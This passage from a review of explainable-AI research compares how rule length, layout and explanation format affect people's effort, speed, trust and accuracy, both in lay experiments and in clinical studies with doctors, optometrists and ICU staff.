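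None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the experiments, had weakly suggested that accuracy might rise with the number of new concepts, possibly because new concepts make people concentrate. In the 2019 results, the estimate was slightly negative and not significantly different from zero.

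People also rated how hard each explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Eight extra lines raised the rating by about 0.4, while asking a counterfactual question instead of a simulation question raised it by one point, so the task affected ratings more than the length of the rules did. The ratings broadly followed response times, which may partly be because anything that slows people down on a crowdsourcing site also lowers their hourly pay.

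### Laying out the same rules differently

In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) presented the same rules in different visual formats. In ordinary text, a condition on age may come first in one rule and third in the next. Their aligned layout gives every feature its own column, so readers can find all the conditions on age by scanning down the page. They also replaced written conditions with small graphics in which the position of a filled cell shows the range of values. In an online experiment, both changes shortened response times without reducing accuracy. Alignment had a very strong effect and the graphics a more moderate one.

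Because the content was identical, the time people saved must have come from the presentation. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of extraneous load than any comparison of short rules with long ones. The result may also help explain why decision tables did so well in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, since a table also lines up its conditions.

The best format also depends on the direction of the question. Yuan and colleagues distinguish between asking what the model will predict from a person's measurements and asking what kind of person receives a given prediction. They mention an older experiment in which structured if-then-else text beat trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that led to a given action. A doctor reading a warning usually asks the first kind of question, while a hospital committee reviewing the model may ask the second.

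### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues doubt that people want short rules. They distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which researchers often group together as "interpretability". One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. A rule that predicts the same outcome for everyone is perfectly comprehensible, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation.

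Five online experiments tested how plausible people find machine-learned rules, collecting nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 participants. Participants saw two rules that fitted the data about equally well, one shorter than the other, and said which they found more plausible. In a pair about edible mushrooms, the short rule had a single condition, on smell, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and brown spores.

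People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities. The rank correlation between length and preference, which can run from −1 to 1, was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. It was close to zero for road accidents and films. There was no significant preference for shorter rules in any domain.

Part of the preference for longer rules came from misreading the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means anyone who is either one, and participants may have read a rule with two conditions the same way, as covering more cases rather than fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with test questions designed to screen out people who made this mistake. The share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11 to 31 percent for cities and from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for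 longer rules disappeared for cities. It remained for mushrooms, with a correlation of 0.28, but that correlation is based on only ten pairs of rules.

Several things could make a longer rule more convincing. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 percent of people judged that Linda, a former student activist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail fitted their picture of her. A longer rule can also describe something more fully. "Has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but a rule that adds the tusks, big ears and grey skin gives a better idea of the animal.

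Fürnkranz and colleagues also asked people how relevant individual conditions seemed. People favoured rules with relevant conditions, and their preference was most closely linked to the relevance of the most relevant condition in each rule. One persuasive condition may be enough to make people favour a rule, and a longer rule has more chances of including one. It also helps if the conditions belong together. In earlier work by the same researchers, many people found a rule about a city's quality of life more plausible if it combined being a European capital of culture with having many book publishers than if it combined the cultural title with the number of airlines founded there.

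A rule can be quick to apply or convincing without being correct. In one pair, the short rule covered 995 films and was right for 52 percent of them, while the longer one covered 55 films and was right for 53 percent. When Fürnkranz and colleagues displayed figures like these, people gave weight to the percentage but not to the number of cases. Adding conditions often raises the percentage and reduces the number of cases, so a long rule can look well supported when it is based on very few. The experiments on speed and those on plausibility can both be right, because a doctor may find a five-condition rule more convincing than a two-condition rule and also take longer to apply it.

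### How much detail people want

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, also found that people preferred fuller explanations, but only up to a point. They worked with Consensus, a system that uses logical rules to reason about events such as illegal fishing. Its full chain of reasoning is too long for most users, so the researchers wrote a program that can shorten it by leaving out repeated facts and purely logical steps, the general rules that link the facts to a conclusion, or background knowledge.

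The study recruited 123 members of the public and analysed the answers of 111. Each person saw six conclusions about ships or the weather, each with a simpler and a fuller explanation side by side, and rated both explanations on five questions, such as whether the explanation was satisfying and whether it seemed complete. People generally rated the fuller explanation higher, and they particularly valued the general rules, which appeared as footnotes. One person wrote that an explanation of fog was "disjointed" without the rules.

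But the complete version did no better than the version without the repetitions, and 65 percent of people said it contained nothing extra that helped them. People disagreed about whether background knowledge was useful. Someone reading about asthma attacks during thunderstorms was glad to learn the humidity, while readers of a heatwave prediction did not need to be told that 35 degrees is more than 25. Blom and colleagues relate these results to the view that a good explanation is moderately abstract, meaning that it is specific enough to identify what would have changed the outcome but omits details that don't help with that.

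Blom and colleagues then repeated the study with five people from the defence sector, using only the maritime scenarios. The experts also tended to rate the fuller explanations higher, often by a point or two out of seven, and they too disliked repetition and trivial steps. Most used the footnotes to confirm what they already thought was obvious. One found a footnote essential because, unexpectedly, the legal definition of illegal fishing activities did not require any fish. The researchers acknowledge that five people are too few for statistical conclusions. Still, the comments suggest that familiar reasoning can be useful to experts, because they may want to check that the system's definition matches their own.

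The study measured which explanation people preferred, not whether either one helped them decide. The side-by-side display probably favoured the fuller version, because people could see what the short one left out. An analyst who saw only the short one might not have felt that anything was missing.

### Comparisons of formats in 2025

Two recent online experiments compared rules with other formats on a practical task. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of an imaginary machine to soft-boil eggs of various birds. The settings included the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. A program had suggested values using Bayesian optimisation, a method engineers use to tune machines. It searches for good settings by trial and builds a statistical model of the results as it goes. The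 suggestions were slightly off, and people had five attempts to correct them.

Everyone first cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. A third of the participants saw a bar chart, a third saw a rule that gave a range for each setting worth changing, and a third read the same advice as a sentence. With explanations, people cooked 54 percent of the eggs perfectly, compared with 29 percent without. Their average rating of mental demand fell from 65 to 59 out of 100, and they reported less effort. The unweighted NASA-TLX average did not change significantly between the two rounds, so reporting it alone would have missed these improvements. The three formats did not differ significantly in success, in the number of attempts or on any of the workload scales.

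The claim that explanations help is less certain than the title implies. The round without explanations always came first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to prevent this, but people could still have become used to the controls. The explanations also contained part of the answer. Someone told to keep the yolk temperature between 61 and 62 degrees can succeed more often without understanding anything about the optimisation.

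The claim that format does not matter also needs qualifying. With 71 people per format, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between two formats, so it could have missed a modest advantage for rules or charts. Chakraborty and colleagues did not record response times, where Lage and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues found their effects.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Some had no AI, some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and general accuracy, and the others also saw one of four explanations:

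- a rule, with figures for how reliably it predicted the AI's answer and how many cases it covered
- a bar chart of feature weights
- the three most similar past applications
- three counterfactuals, meaning altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite answer

Each person decided eight practice cases with feedback, then eight more without it. Cau and Spano expected feature weights to produce the most accurate decisions, but they found no reliable difference in accuracy between any of the six groups, including the group without AI. Counterfactuals came closest to an improvement, with a p-value of 0.015, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. However, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights. Twelve people called the rules useful and easy to follow, and another twelve complained that they were hard to understand, often because the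 rules came without reasons.

Cau and Spano measured load with a single question about how difficult each decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7. People rated decisions about 0.4 points easier when the AI expressed high confidence. The AI's confidence may have reassured them, or the AI may have been more confident about applications that were easier to judge anyway. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw counterfactuals also reported less difficulty when the AI was right.

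In these experiments too, people can believe they understand an explanation when they do not. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on what information explanations included and left out. According to Cau and Spano, the explanations that people perceived as easy were both more intelligible and more misleading. An easy format can encourage readers to draw conclusions that the explanation does not support.

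### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Those that found an advantage for short rules mostly timed people, while those that found an advantage for longer ones asked people what they preferred or believed. A change that improves one measure can worsen the other, so a designer has to know whether the goal is faster reading or greater acceptance, which is desirable only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

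The experiments also differed in what participants had to remember. Lage and colleagues kept the rules in view, so people who lost track could look again, and longer rules added seconds to their response times. In the Island Game, people had to work from memory, and they made worse moves with the longest rule. Length therefore probably matters more for a model that doctors are supposed to learn than for an explanation that stays on the screen.

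Task difficulty has a less regular effect. In the egg experiment, people usually failed without help, which left a lot of room for any explanation to improve their results. In the alien experiments, people could always find the answer by reading carefully, and extra complexity only made this take longer. For loans, which the participants knew little about, none of the formats gave them a reliable way to tell good applications from bad.

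Researchers also have to decide whether longer rules should be more accurate. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and in each case the rules were the whole model. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose pairs of rules that fitted the data about equally well. Both approaches isolate the effect of length, but designers often have to choose between a short rule that approximates the model poorly and a long one that approximates it well.

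Suppose the model answers yes or no. A short rule agrees with it in 85 percent of cases, and people apply that rule correctly 95 percent of the time. A long rule agrees with it in 97 percent of cases, but people apply it correctly only 90 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, people who use the short rule will predict the model's answer correctly in 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 82 percent of cases. (The second term covers cases in which the rule is wrong and the person makes a mistake that cancels the error.) People who use the long rule will be right in 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10, or about 88 percent. They predict the model better even though their rule is harder to use. If the two rules agreed with the model equally often, people would predict it better with the short one.

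### What the results mean for experts

Some of these findings should apply to specialists. Lining up conditions in columns makes a page easier to search, and cardiologists have to search pages too. Few doctors have a schema for the precision and coverage figures that came with the loan rules, or for a term that a model's developers made up, so they would probably have the same difficulty with new concepts as participants in the alien experiments.

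The findings on length are harder to transfer to experts, because most of the researchers deliberately kept expertise out of their experiments. Lage and colleagues used aliens for this reason. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose subjects that people could follow but not judge reliably, so they would have to rely on common sense. The loan participants rated their experience of loan approval at 1.8 out of 5 on average, and Cau and Spano advise caution in applying the results to experts. These experiments support the first prediction of cognitive load theory, that people new to the conditions need more time or effort for a longer rule, but they hardly test the other two, on expertise and familiarity.

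Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed 100 students pairs of models of different sizes. The students found the larger models more understandable when the subject was labour agreements, which the researchers expected them to know about. They preferred the smaller models when the subject was the choice of contact lenses, which the researchers expected them to know little about. This is roughly what cognitive load theory predicts if familiar conditions add little load. But the researchers assumed the students' knowledge and asked for opinions instead of testing understanding, and two subjects can differ in many ways besides familiarity. Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short, and preferred a display that gave a weight to every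 attribute.

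## Controlled experiments with clinicians and other domain experts

Clinicians already have schemas for much of what a medical AI explanation contains, so cognitive load theory predicts they will gain less than beginners from a short or simple one. Researchers have given working clinicians and medical students similar cases with different explanations, and compared their reported effort, time taken and accuracy.

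### One diagnosis in four formats

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to vary the layout of an explanation without adding medical evidence, which makes their experiment a test of extraneous load. Twenty-two general practitioners aged 27 to 39, all with more than two years of clinical experience, diagnosed simulated patients with lung disease, where early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation can cause similar symptoms and look alike on a scan. For each patient, the doctor had up to 90 seconds to read the history, test results and imaging findings. A conversational AI system then gave its diagnosis and an explanation, and the doctor picked one of three diagnoses.

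The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, or text with the key passages highlighted. Chu and colleagues also made the AI wrong more often in half of the trials, which gave eight combinations of format and reliability. Every doctor worked through five patients in each combination, 40 in total, and the order varied from doctor to doctor. After each set of five, the doctors filled in the NASA-TLX and a questionnaire on trust.

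| Format | Load score | Seconds per patient, reliable AI | Seconds per patient, unreliable AI | Correct diagnoses | Trust (out of 5) | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 79 | 107 | 97.3% | 4.05 | 5 |
| Table | 7.34 | 85 | 91 | 96.8% | 3.02 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 87 | 96 | 96.4% | 4.17 | 8 |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 99 | 113 | 95.5% | 3.53 | 2 |

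The decision tree had a significantly lower load score than each of the other formats. Chu and colleagues do not give the range of possible scores, but the tree scored slightly more than one standard deviation below the flowchart. They suggest that the tree's branches saved doctors from switching back and forth between pieces of information. They also think the flowchart contained more boxes and paths. If so, the two formats differed in how much they showed as well as in layout.

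Doctors trusted highlighted text most, although it had the second-highest load score. Eight doctors preferred it, and four could not choose. Those who liked it said that current chatbots had made the format familiar, and that it kept the whole clinical context, as in their normal reading. The results did not support any of Chu and colleagues' predictions, which were that tables would be the least demanding format, that doctors would trust trees most and highlighted text least, and that they would prefer trees.

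Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but the experiment had little chance of finding a difference. Each format accounts for 220 diagnoses, so the percentages in the table amount to six wrong answers with the tree, seven with the table, eight with highlighted text and ten with the flowchart. A study would need roughly 1,700 diagnoses per format, even if every diagnosis were independent, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between the tree and the flowchart. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the high accuracy, the choice among only three answers and the small sample limit their conclusions. They also had no group without an explanation, so the experiment can compare the four formats but can't show that any of them is better than a diagnosis alone.

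The ranking of the formats by speed changed with the AI's reliability. The tree was the fastest format when the AI was usually right, but it took 28 seconds longer when the AI was less reliable, while the table took only six seconds longer. Chu and colleagues think that doctors spent the extra time checking the advice. A tree may be quick to follow but slow for a doubtful reader to verify, because each branch depends on the one above. Doctors took 14 seconds longer on average with the less reliable AI but did not report a significantly higher load, so their ratings did not reflect the extra checking.

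### Trees, feature weights and scorecards

Decision trees were less popular with ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors to review COVID-19 patients whom a model had assigned to hospital or home care. For each patient, the doctors saw three explanations:

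- a SHAP chart of feature weights
- a small decision tree, which a program had grown to imitate the model for patients similar to this one
- a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the probabilities of different findings depend on one another

The doctors preferred the chart overall. Infectious disease specialists chose it in 72 percent of cases. Emergency doctors were more divided, choosing the chart in 44 percent of cases and the tree in 36 percent. Doctors with at least ten years of experience were almost evenly split, with 48 percent for the chart and 44 percent for the tree. Two doctors also thought aloud as they worked. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on the chart and more than 30 seconds on the tree. They spent 20 to 30 seconds on the network but often skipped it because they did not understand it, so a shorter time did not always mean an easier explanation.

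Bergomi and colleagues and Chu and colleagues probably disagree about trees because they tested different kinds. The trees in the lung experiment showed the steps of a diagnosis, whereas the Pavia program chose whatever questions best reproduced the model's answers, and nothing ensured that a doctor would ask them in that order. Still, the emergency doctor who thought aloud liked the trees because they resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors have in mind. Infectious disease specialists usually take longer over a decision and weigh more factors. Specialists may therefore have schemas for a form of reasoning as well as for its content, and those schemas may differ between departments of the same hospital.

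The experiment by Bergomi and colleagues could not show which explanation led to better decisions, because doctors judged each prediction only after seeing all three explanations. The doctors agreed with 86 percent of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately made half of them wrong.

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024) describes an experiment in which 87 optometrists decided whether to refer patients with signs of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They made 51 percent of referral decisions correctly without AI and 58 percent with a bare prediction. Accuracy was 60 percent when the software also listed the three most important features and 62 percent when it showed a scorecard. The scorecard's four-point advantage over the bare prediction is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance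 in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded from the same research that explanations did not make the optometrists more accurate and added uncertainty about when to trust the AI.

The optometrists took a fifth less time with only the AI's prediction than without AI, but adding either explanation removed about 70 percent of that saving. The scorecard did lead to fewer unnecessary treatments, and optometrists found it more helpful. The AI alone was more accurate than the optometrists were with any kind of support.

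### Less effort and better answers

Lower effort clearly went with better answers in only one of these experiments, *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023). Herm recruited 271 medical students online and analysed the answers of 246. He chose students partly because experienced physicians might already be biased for or against AI systems. The students decided whether a chest X-ray showed COVID-19, with help from a neural network that was 96 percent accurate on test images. Each student saw one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five types of explanation, then rated the effort of each decision from 1 to 7.

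| Explanation | What it shows | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 | 49% | 73 s |
| "How" | How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 s |
| "How to" | What change to the image would reverse the model's answer | 5 | 65% | 50 s |
| "What else" | Similar images that received the same answer | 4 | 68% | 60 s |
| "Why not" | Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 s |
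| "Why" | The part of the image that the model relied on | 2 | 87% | 35 s |

The explanation types rank in the same order by effort as by accuracy, except that two types tied at a median effort of 5. The order by time differs slightly. Students found similar images less demanding than the "how" and "how to" explanations but spent eight to ten seconds longer on them, presumably because there were several pictures to look at. Herm also adapted Paas and van Merriënboer's efficiency formula, which combines effort and performance, to include time. Only the "why" and "why not" explanations had positive efficiency scores, at 0.34 and 0.23.

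Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy. Judging by the p-value of 0.024, Herm calculated this from the average accuracy at each of the seven points on the effort scale, so it doesn't show how well one student's effort predicts that student's accuracy. Such averages usually correlate much more strongly than individual answers. The answers that students rated as extremely easy were not the most accurate. Herm suggests that this may be chance, or that people become careless when a task demands too little of them.

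The students were right 49 percent of the time without an explanation, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. They evidently could not read these X-rays unaided, so any hint about the network's answer was useful, and they could do very well by following a network that was nearly always right. The "why" explanation may have been best at conveying the network's answer rather than at helping someone judge an X-ray. A radiologist would gain much less from it. Herm also expects the ranking to change as people get used to such systems, because the fuller "how" and "what else" explanations might stop overwhelming them.

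### Adding detail step by step

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, recruited 28 clinicians in the United States (17 radiologists, five oncologists and six others who diagnose breast cancer) with an average of nine years of experience. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, with advice from an AI system that was 81 percent accurate.

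Each clinician went through five stages of ten images. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, the system gave its classification, and in the third it added a probability for each of the three answers. In the fourth it also marked the tumour's predicted location, and in the fifth it distinguished areas of higher and lower confidence.

Clinicians were more accurate with every version of the system than without it. They were right in about 74 percent of cases when they saw the classification, alone or with probabilities. Accuracy fell to about 66 percent when the system marked the tumour (p = 0.005) and stayed at about 67 percent when it added confidence levels (p = 0.009). With the fullest explanation, clinicians also took longer and found the advice harder to understand than with the classification alone.

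The effort ratings did not reflect the decline in accuracy. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, analysed answers from 28 clinicians, apparently the same people, in a study of the same design. Mental demand for each explained version differed from that for the bare classification by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and none of the differences was significant. Stress rose by 0.4 points when the system first marked the tumour (p = 0.015). Rezaeian and colleagues write that the most detailed version increased mental demand, but their estimate for it is slightly lower than for the bare classification.

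Clinicians' agreement with the AI did not rise when the tumour was marked, and it fell with the fullest explanation. This suggests that the marks did not mislead them by making them accept the AI's answer too readily. The stages came in the same order for everyone, so clinicians saw the most detailed explanations when they were most tired. If the AI did worse on the images in the later stages, clinicians who agreed with it as often as before would also have done worse, whatever the explanation. Rezaeian and colleagues would have needed to vary the order of the versions, and the images that went with each, to rule out both possibilities.

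An explanation cannot do much for recommendations that are of little use in themselves. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression, with or without a recommended antidepressant and with one of several forms of explanation. They scored each treatment choice by whether it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices.

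### Specialists and non-specialists

To test whether guidance helps experts less, researchers can give the same task to people with different training. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often review chest X-rays but have little formal training in it. Each doctor reviewed eight patients and received correct written findings and a correct diagnosis for each. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The advice was labeled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

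The arrows raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency doctors by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). They raised radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12). The internal medicine and emergency doctors reached 87 percent accuracy when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and marked with arrows, almost the same as radiologists who had unmarked advice labelled as human (88 percent).

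The two gains are only about two points apart, and the main analysis did not test whether they differed, so these results do not show that the arrows helped one group but not the other. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they reached 95 percent with marked AI advice. Gaube and colleagues noticed that on the hardest X-ray the arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably. Similarly, in the gas simulation for schoolchildren, extra guidance helped even the more knowledgeable pupils once the material was difficult enough.

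Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may not need an arrow because the written findings already indicate where to look. Kalyuga would call the arrow redundant. But the radiologists did not become less accurate with arrows, unlike the actors and academics who had to read notes on *Othello*, perhaps because an arrow is easier to ignore than a line of modern English under every line of verse. The experiment measured neither load nor reading time, so we can't tell whether the arrows took the radiologists any effort. The doctors also counted as accurate whenever they agreed with the advice, so the arrows might only have made the advice more persuasive, which would be harmful if the advice were wrong.

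Eye tracking can also show how experts process an explanation. In an earlier study without AI, Stephan Dreiseitl and colleagues recorded the gaze of 16 people examining 28 images of skin lesions. Experts were faster and more accurate than people with less training, and they had fewer fixations (points where the eyes pause). They seemed to recognise the lesion as a pattern, much as a chess master recognises a position.

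Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained an AI system on explanations that dermatologists had written. The system justified each diagnosis with the visual features that dermatologists use to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole, which it described in words and marked on the image. In the experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with an AI system that gave no explanations and then with the explainable one, while a webcam or a dedicated eye tracker recorded their eye movements.

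The dermatologists' average accuracy, counting melanomas and moles equally, rose from 79.9 percent with the plain system to 82.7 percent with the system that gave explanations (p = 0.013). Only 34 of the 76 dermatologists improved, while 20 did worse and 22 did not change. All the dermatologists used the system with explanations second, on images they had already seen, so some of the small average gain may come from the second look. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a later dermatology experiment in which clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation.

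The dermatologists' eyes paused more often when lesions were complex and when the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as higher cognitive load. If so, the load was highest in the cases where a hospital would most want a doctor to look carefully.

### Time spent and time saved

An explanation takes time to read, but it can also shorten a search. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, ophthalmologists looked for fungal infection in microscope images of the cornea. Novices were slower with a bare AI prediction than without AI. Adding a map of the areas behind the prediction made them faster than with the bare prediction (p = 0.045) and increased their gain in accuracy. More experienced ophthalmologists' times followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant. A novice who gets only a prediction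 may have to search the image for what the AI found.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a similar time saving for six ophthalmologists who screened retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes. They were faster with explained predictions than with predictions alone or no AI. AI also made them more accurate overall. Explanations added only a little to this, except in mild disease, where accuracy improved significantly only with explanations.

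In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight sleep scorers counted arousals, the brief awakenings in a recording of a night's sleep, using AI with or without explanations. They either saw the AI's suggestions from the start or scored the recording themselves and then used the AI as a check. Explanations roughly doubled the time they took, and so did using the AI as a later check instead of from the start. If the two effects multiply, the slowest arrangement took about four times as long as the fastest.

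The slowest arrangement also produced the most accurate counts, the least bias and the smallest differences between participants. But six of the eight participants preferred to start with the AI's suggestions, because this was faster and gave them more confidence. One participant worked faster with explanations than without, and several consulted them only when they wanted to, so explanations might slow people less with practice. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines the same trade-off between efficiency and accuracy among ophthalmologists.

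These results suggest that how long experts take depends on what the explanation is for. Marking one spot on an image shows a doctor where to look, while explaining many events in a long recording gives a scorer much more to check. Clinicians also slow down when they have reason to doubt the advice. The breast cancer specialists took longer when the AI reported confidence below 90 percent, and so did the general practitioners when the AI was less reliable.

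### Effort set beside accuracy

The table lists the main results on the effect of the explanation, not the effect of AI advice compared with no advice.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effort | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 22 general practitioners | Tree, table, highlighted text, flowchart | Lowest with tree, highest with flowchart | Longest with flowchart | No significant difference |
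| Herm | 246 medical students | Five types and no explanation | Lowest with "why" | Shortest with "why" | Highest with "why" |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 breast cancer clinicians | Four levels of detail | Mental demand unchanged, stress higher at one level | Longer at the fullest level | About 7 points lower at the two fullest levels |
| *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* | 87 optometrists | Bare prediction, top features, scorecard | – | Longer with either explanation | 2 to 4 points higher, not a reliable gain |
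| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 hospital doctors | Feature weights, tree, Bayesian network | Weights rated easiest to understand | Longest with tree (two doctors) | Not compared |
| Gaube and colleagues | 223 physicians | With and without arrows | Not measured | Not measured | Higher for non-radiologists, no significant gain for radiologists |
| Chanda and colleagues | 76 dermatologists | Plain and explained AI | More fixations on disagreements and complex lesions | – | 2.8 points higher |
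| *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* | Ophthalmologists | Plain and explained AI | – | Shorter for novices | Higher, mostly for novices |
| *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* | 6 ophthalmologists | Plain and explained AI | – | Shorter | Slightly higher |
| *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* | 8 sleep scorers | Plain and explained AI | – | About twice as long | Best when the explained AI served as a later check |

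Three of these studies reported both effort and accuracy for each explanation, but lower effort came with better decisions only in Herm's study, in which students interpreted X-rays. The other two tested practising clinicians. In the lung experiment, the least demanding format made no measurable difference to accuracy, and in the breast cancer experiment, accuracy fell without any change in mental demand. Speed was not consistently related to accuracy either. Faster work came with slightly better decisions in the two eye-disease experiments that compared plain and explained AI, but sleep scorers were most accurate when they worked most slowly.

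The optometrists did find referrals less challenging and less frustrating with AI, and they were more accurate. But the comparison was with having no AI, so the benefit may have come from the prediction rather than from any explanation of it.

These results fit cognitive load theory better than the design advice drawn from it, because a clinician with one patient on the screen and no interruptions may be well below the point of overload. To test this, researchers would have to add the pressures of a ward, such as a second task or a strict deadline, and see whether the formats with lower load ratings then led to fewer mistakes. None of these experiments separated the length of an explanation from the familiarity of its conditions.

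All of these participants worked or trained in health care, and most judged images. Lawyers, engineers and loan officers mostly read text and figures, so the arrows and highlighted areas that helped some doctors have no obvious counterpart in their work. The five people from the defence sector in Blom and colleagues' study rated explanations but made no decisions that the researchers could score. A designer could lay out a credit file as a tree, a table or highlighted text just as easily as a patient's record. But emergency doctors and infectious disease specialists in a single hospital disagreed about trees, so a credit analyst might well find a different format easiest.

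## Interviews with experts and records of experts at work

In the experiments with clinicians, researchers decided what counted as a good result and scored it. Interviews about what experts would accept at work, and records of their conversations with a chatbot during a long task, reveal problems that effort ratings or accuracy scores can miss. For example, experts may find a rule easy to understand and still not want it on their screens.

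### A rule that physicians understood and rejected

Mechanical ventilators push air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe adequately, and staff must keep adjusting settings such as the volume of each breath. IntelliLung, an EU-funded project, is developing an AI system to recommend these settings. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) designed screens to explain the recommendations in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* and showed them to four physicians and four nurses who worked in intensive care at a German university hospital.

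In an earlier questionnaire, future users judged sketches of 17 kinds of explanation and selected five, including a rule. Jung and colleagues drew the rule as an if-then sentence and as a decision tree, both of which only approximated how the system would reach its recommendation. The four physicians preferred the sentence and correctly described its meaning. Three agreed that the rule was easy to understand and the fourth gave no answer, but all four rated it unsuitable for everyday clinical work.

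They thought that the rule would make the system look simpler than it was, and that less experienced colleagues might learn wrong or unvalidated rules from it. They said that a note explaining that the rule was only an approximation would take up additional resources. Three of the four mentioned "false security" in their comments. They objected so strongly that Jung and colleagues never showed the rule to the nurses.

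The physicians doubted that the rule was faithful, though they did not dispute that it was easy to follow, which is the main argument for rules in cognitive load theory. The ease made the problem worse, because readers of a clear but incomplete rule may not realize that they have missed something, as they would when struggling with a dense chart. The physicians' worry about junior colleagues also follows from the theory's account of learning, in which guidance can give beginners a schema whether or not it is correct.

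The physicians were happier with a bar chart of the most important inputs, possibly because they could not use it to set the next patient's ventilator without the system, as they might be tempted to do with a rule. Such charts can mislead too, and the physicians still had doubts about this one. One asked what consequences to draw from it.

Only four people took part, all from a research group that was helping to develop the system. They discussed each explanation together before rating it individually, so one strong objection may have swayed the others. They also saw mock-ups with invented data. Their worry about a false picture of the system applies only to rules that imitate another model.

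Jung and colleagues showed physicians and nurses three versions of a list of the data behind a recommendation. All of them had worked in intensive care for at least nine years and had a lot of experience choosing ventilator settings, but the nurses wanted less detail than the physicians. The physicians chose the version that gave every value and the time of its measurement. The nurses chose the one that only marked each item as available or missing, and two of them complained that the other versions had too much information. The two groups also disagreed about what to show when no input was unusual. The physicians wanted a line confirming that there was no warning, and the nurses wanted an empty space.

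Jung and colleagues suggest that nurses make rapid adjustments at the bedside, while physicians fit a recommendation into a broader diagnosis. The physicians' involvement in the project may also have made them more interested in detail. Either way, the nurses' preference for brevity did not come from a lack of clinical experience.

### Explanations that fit the clinician's own picture

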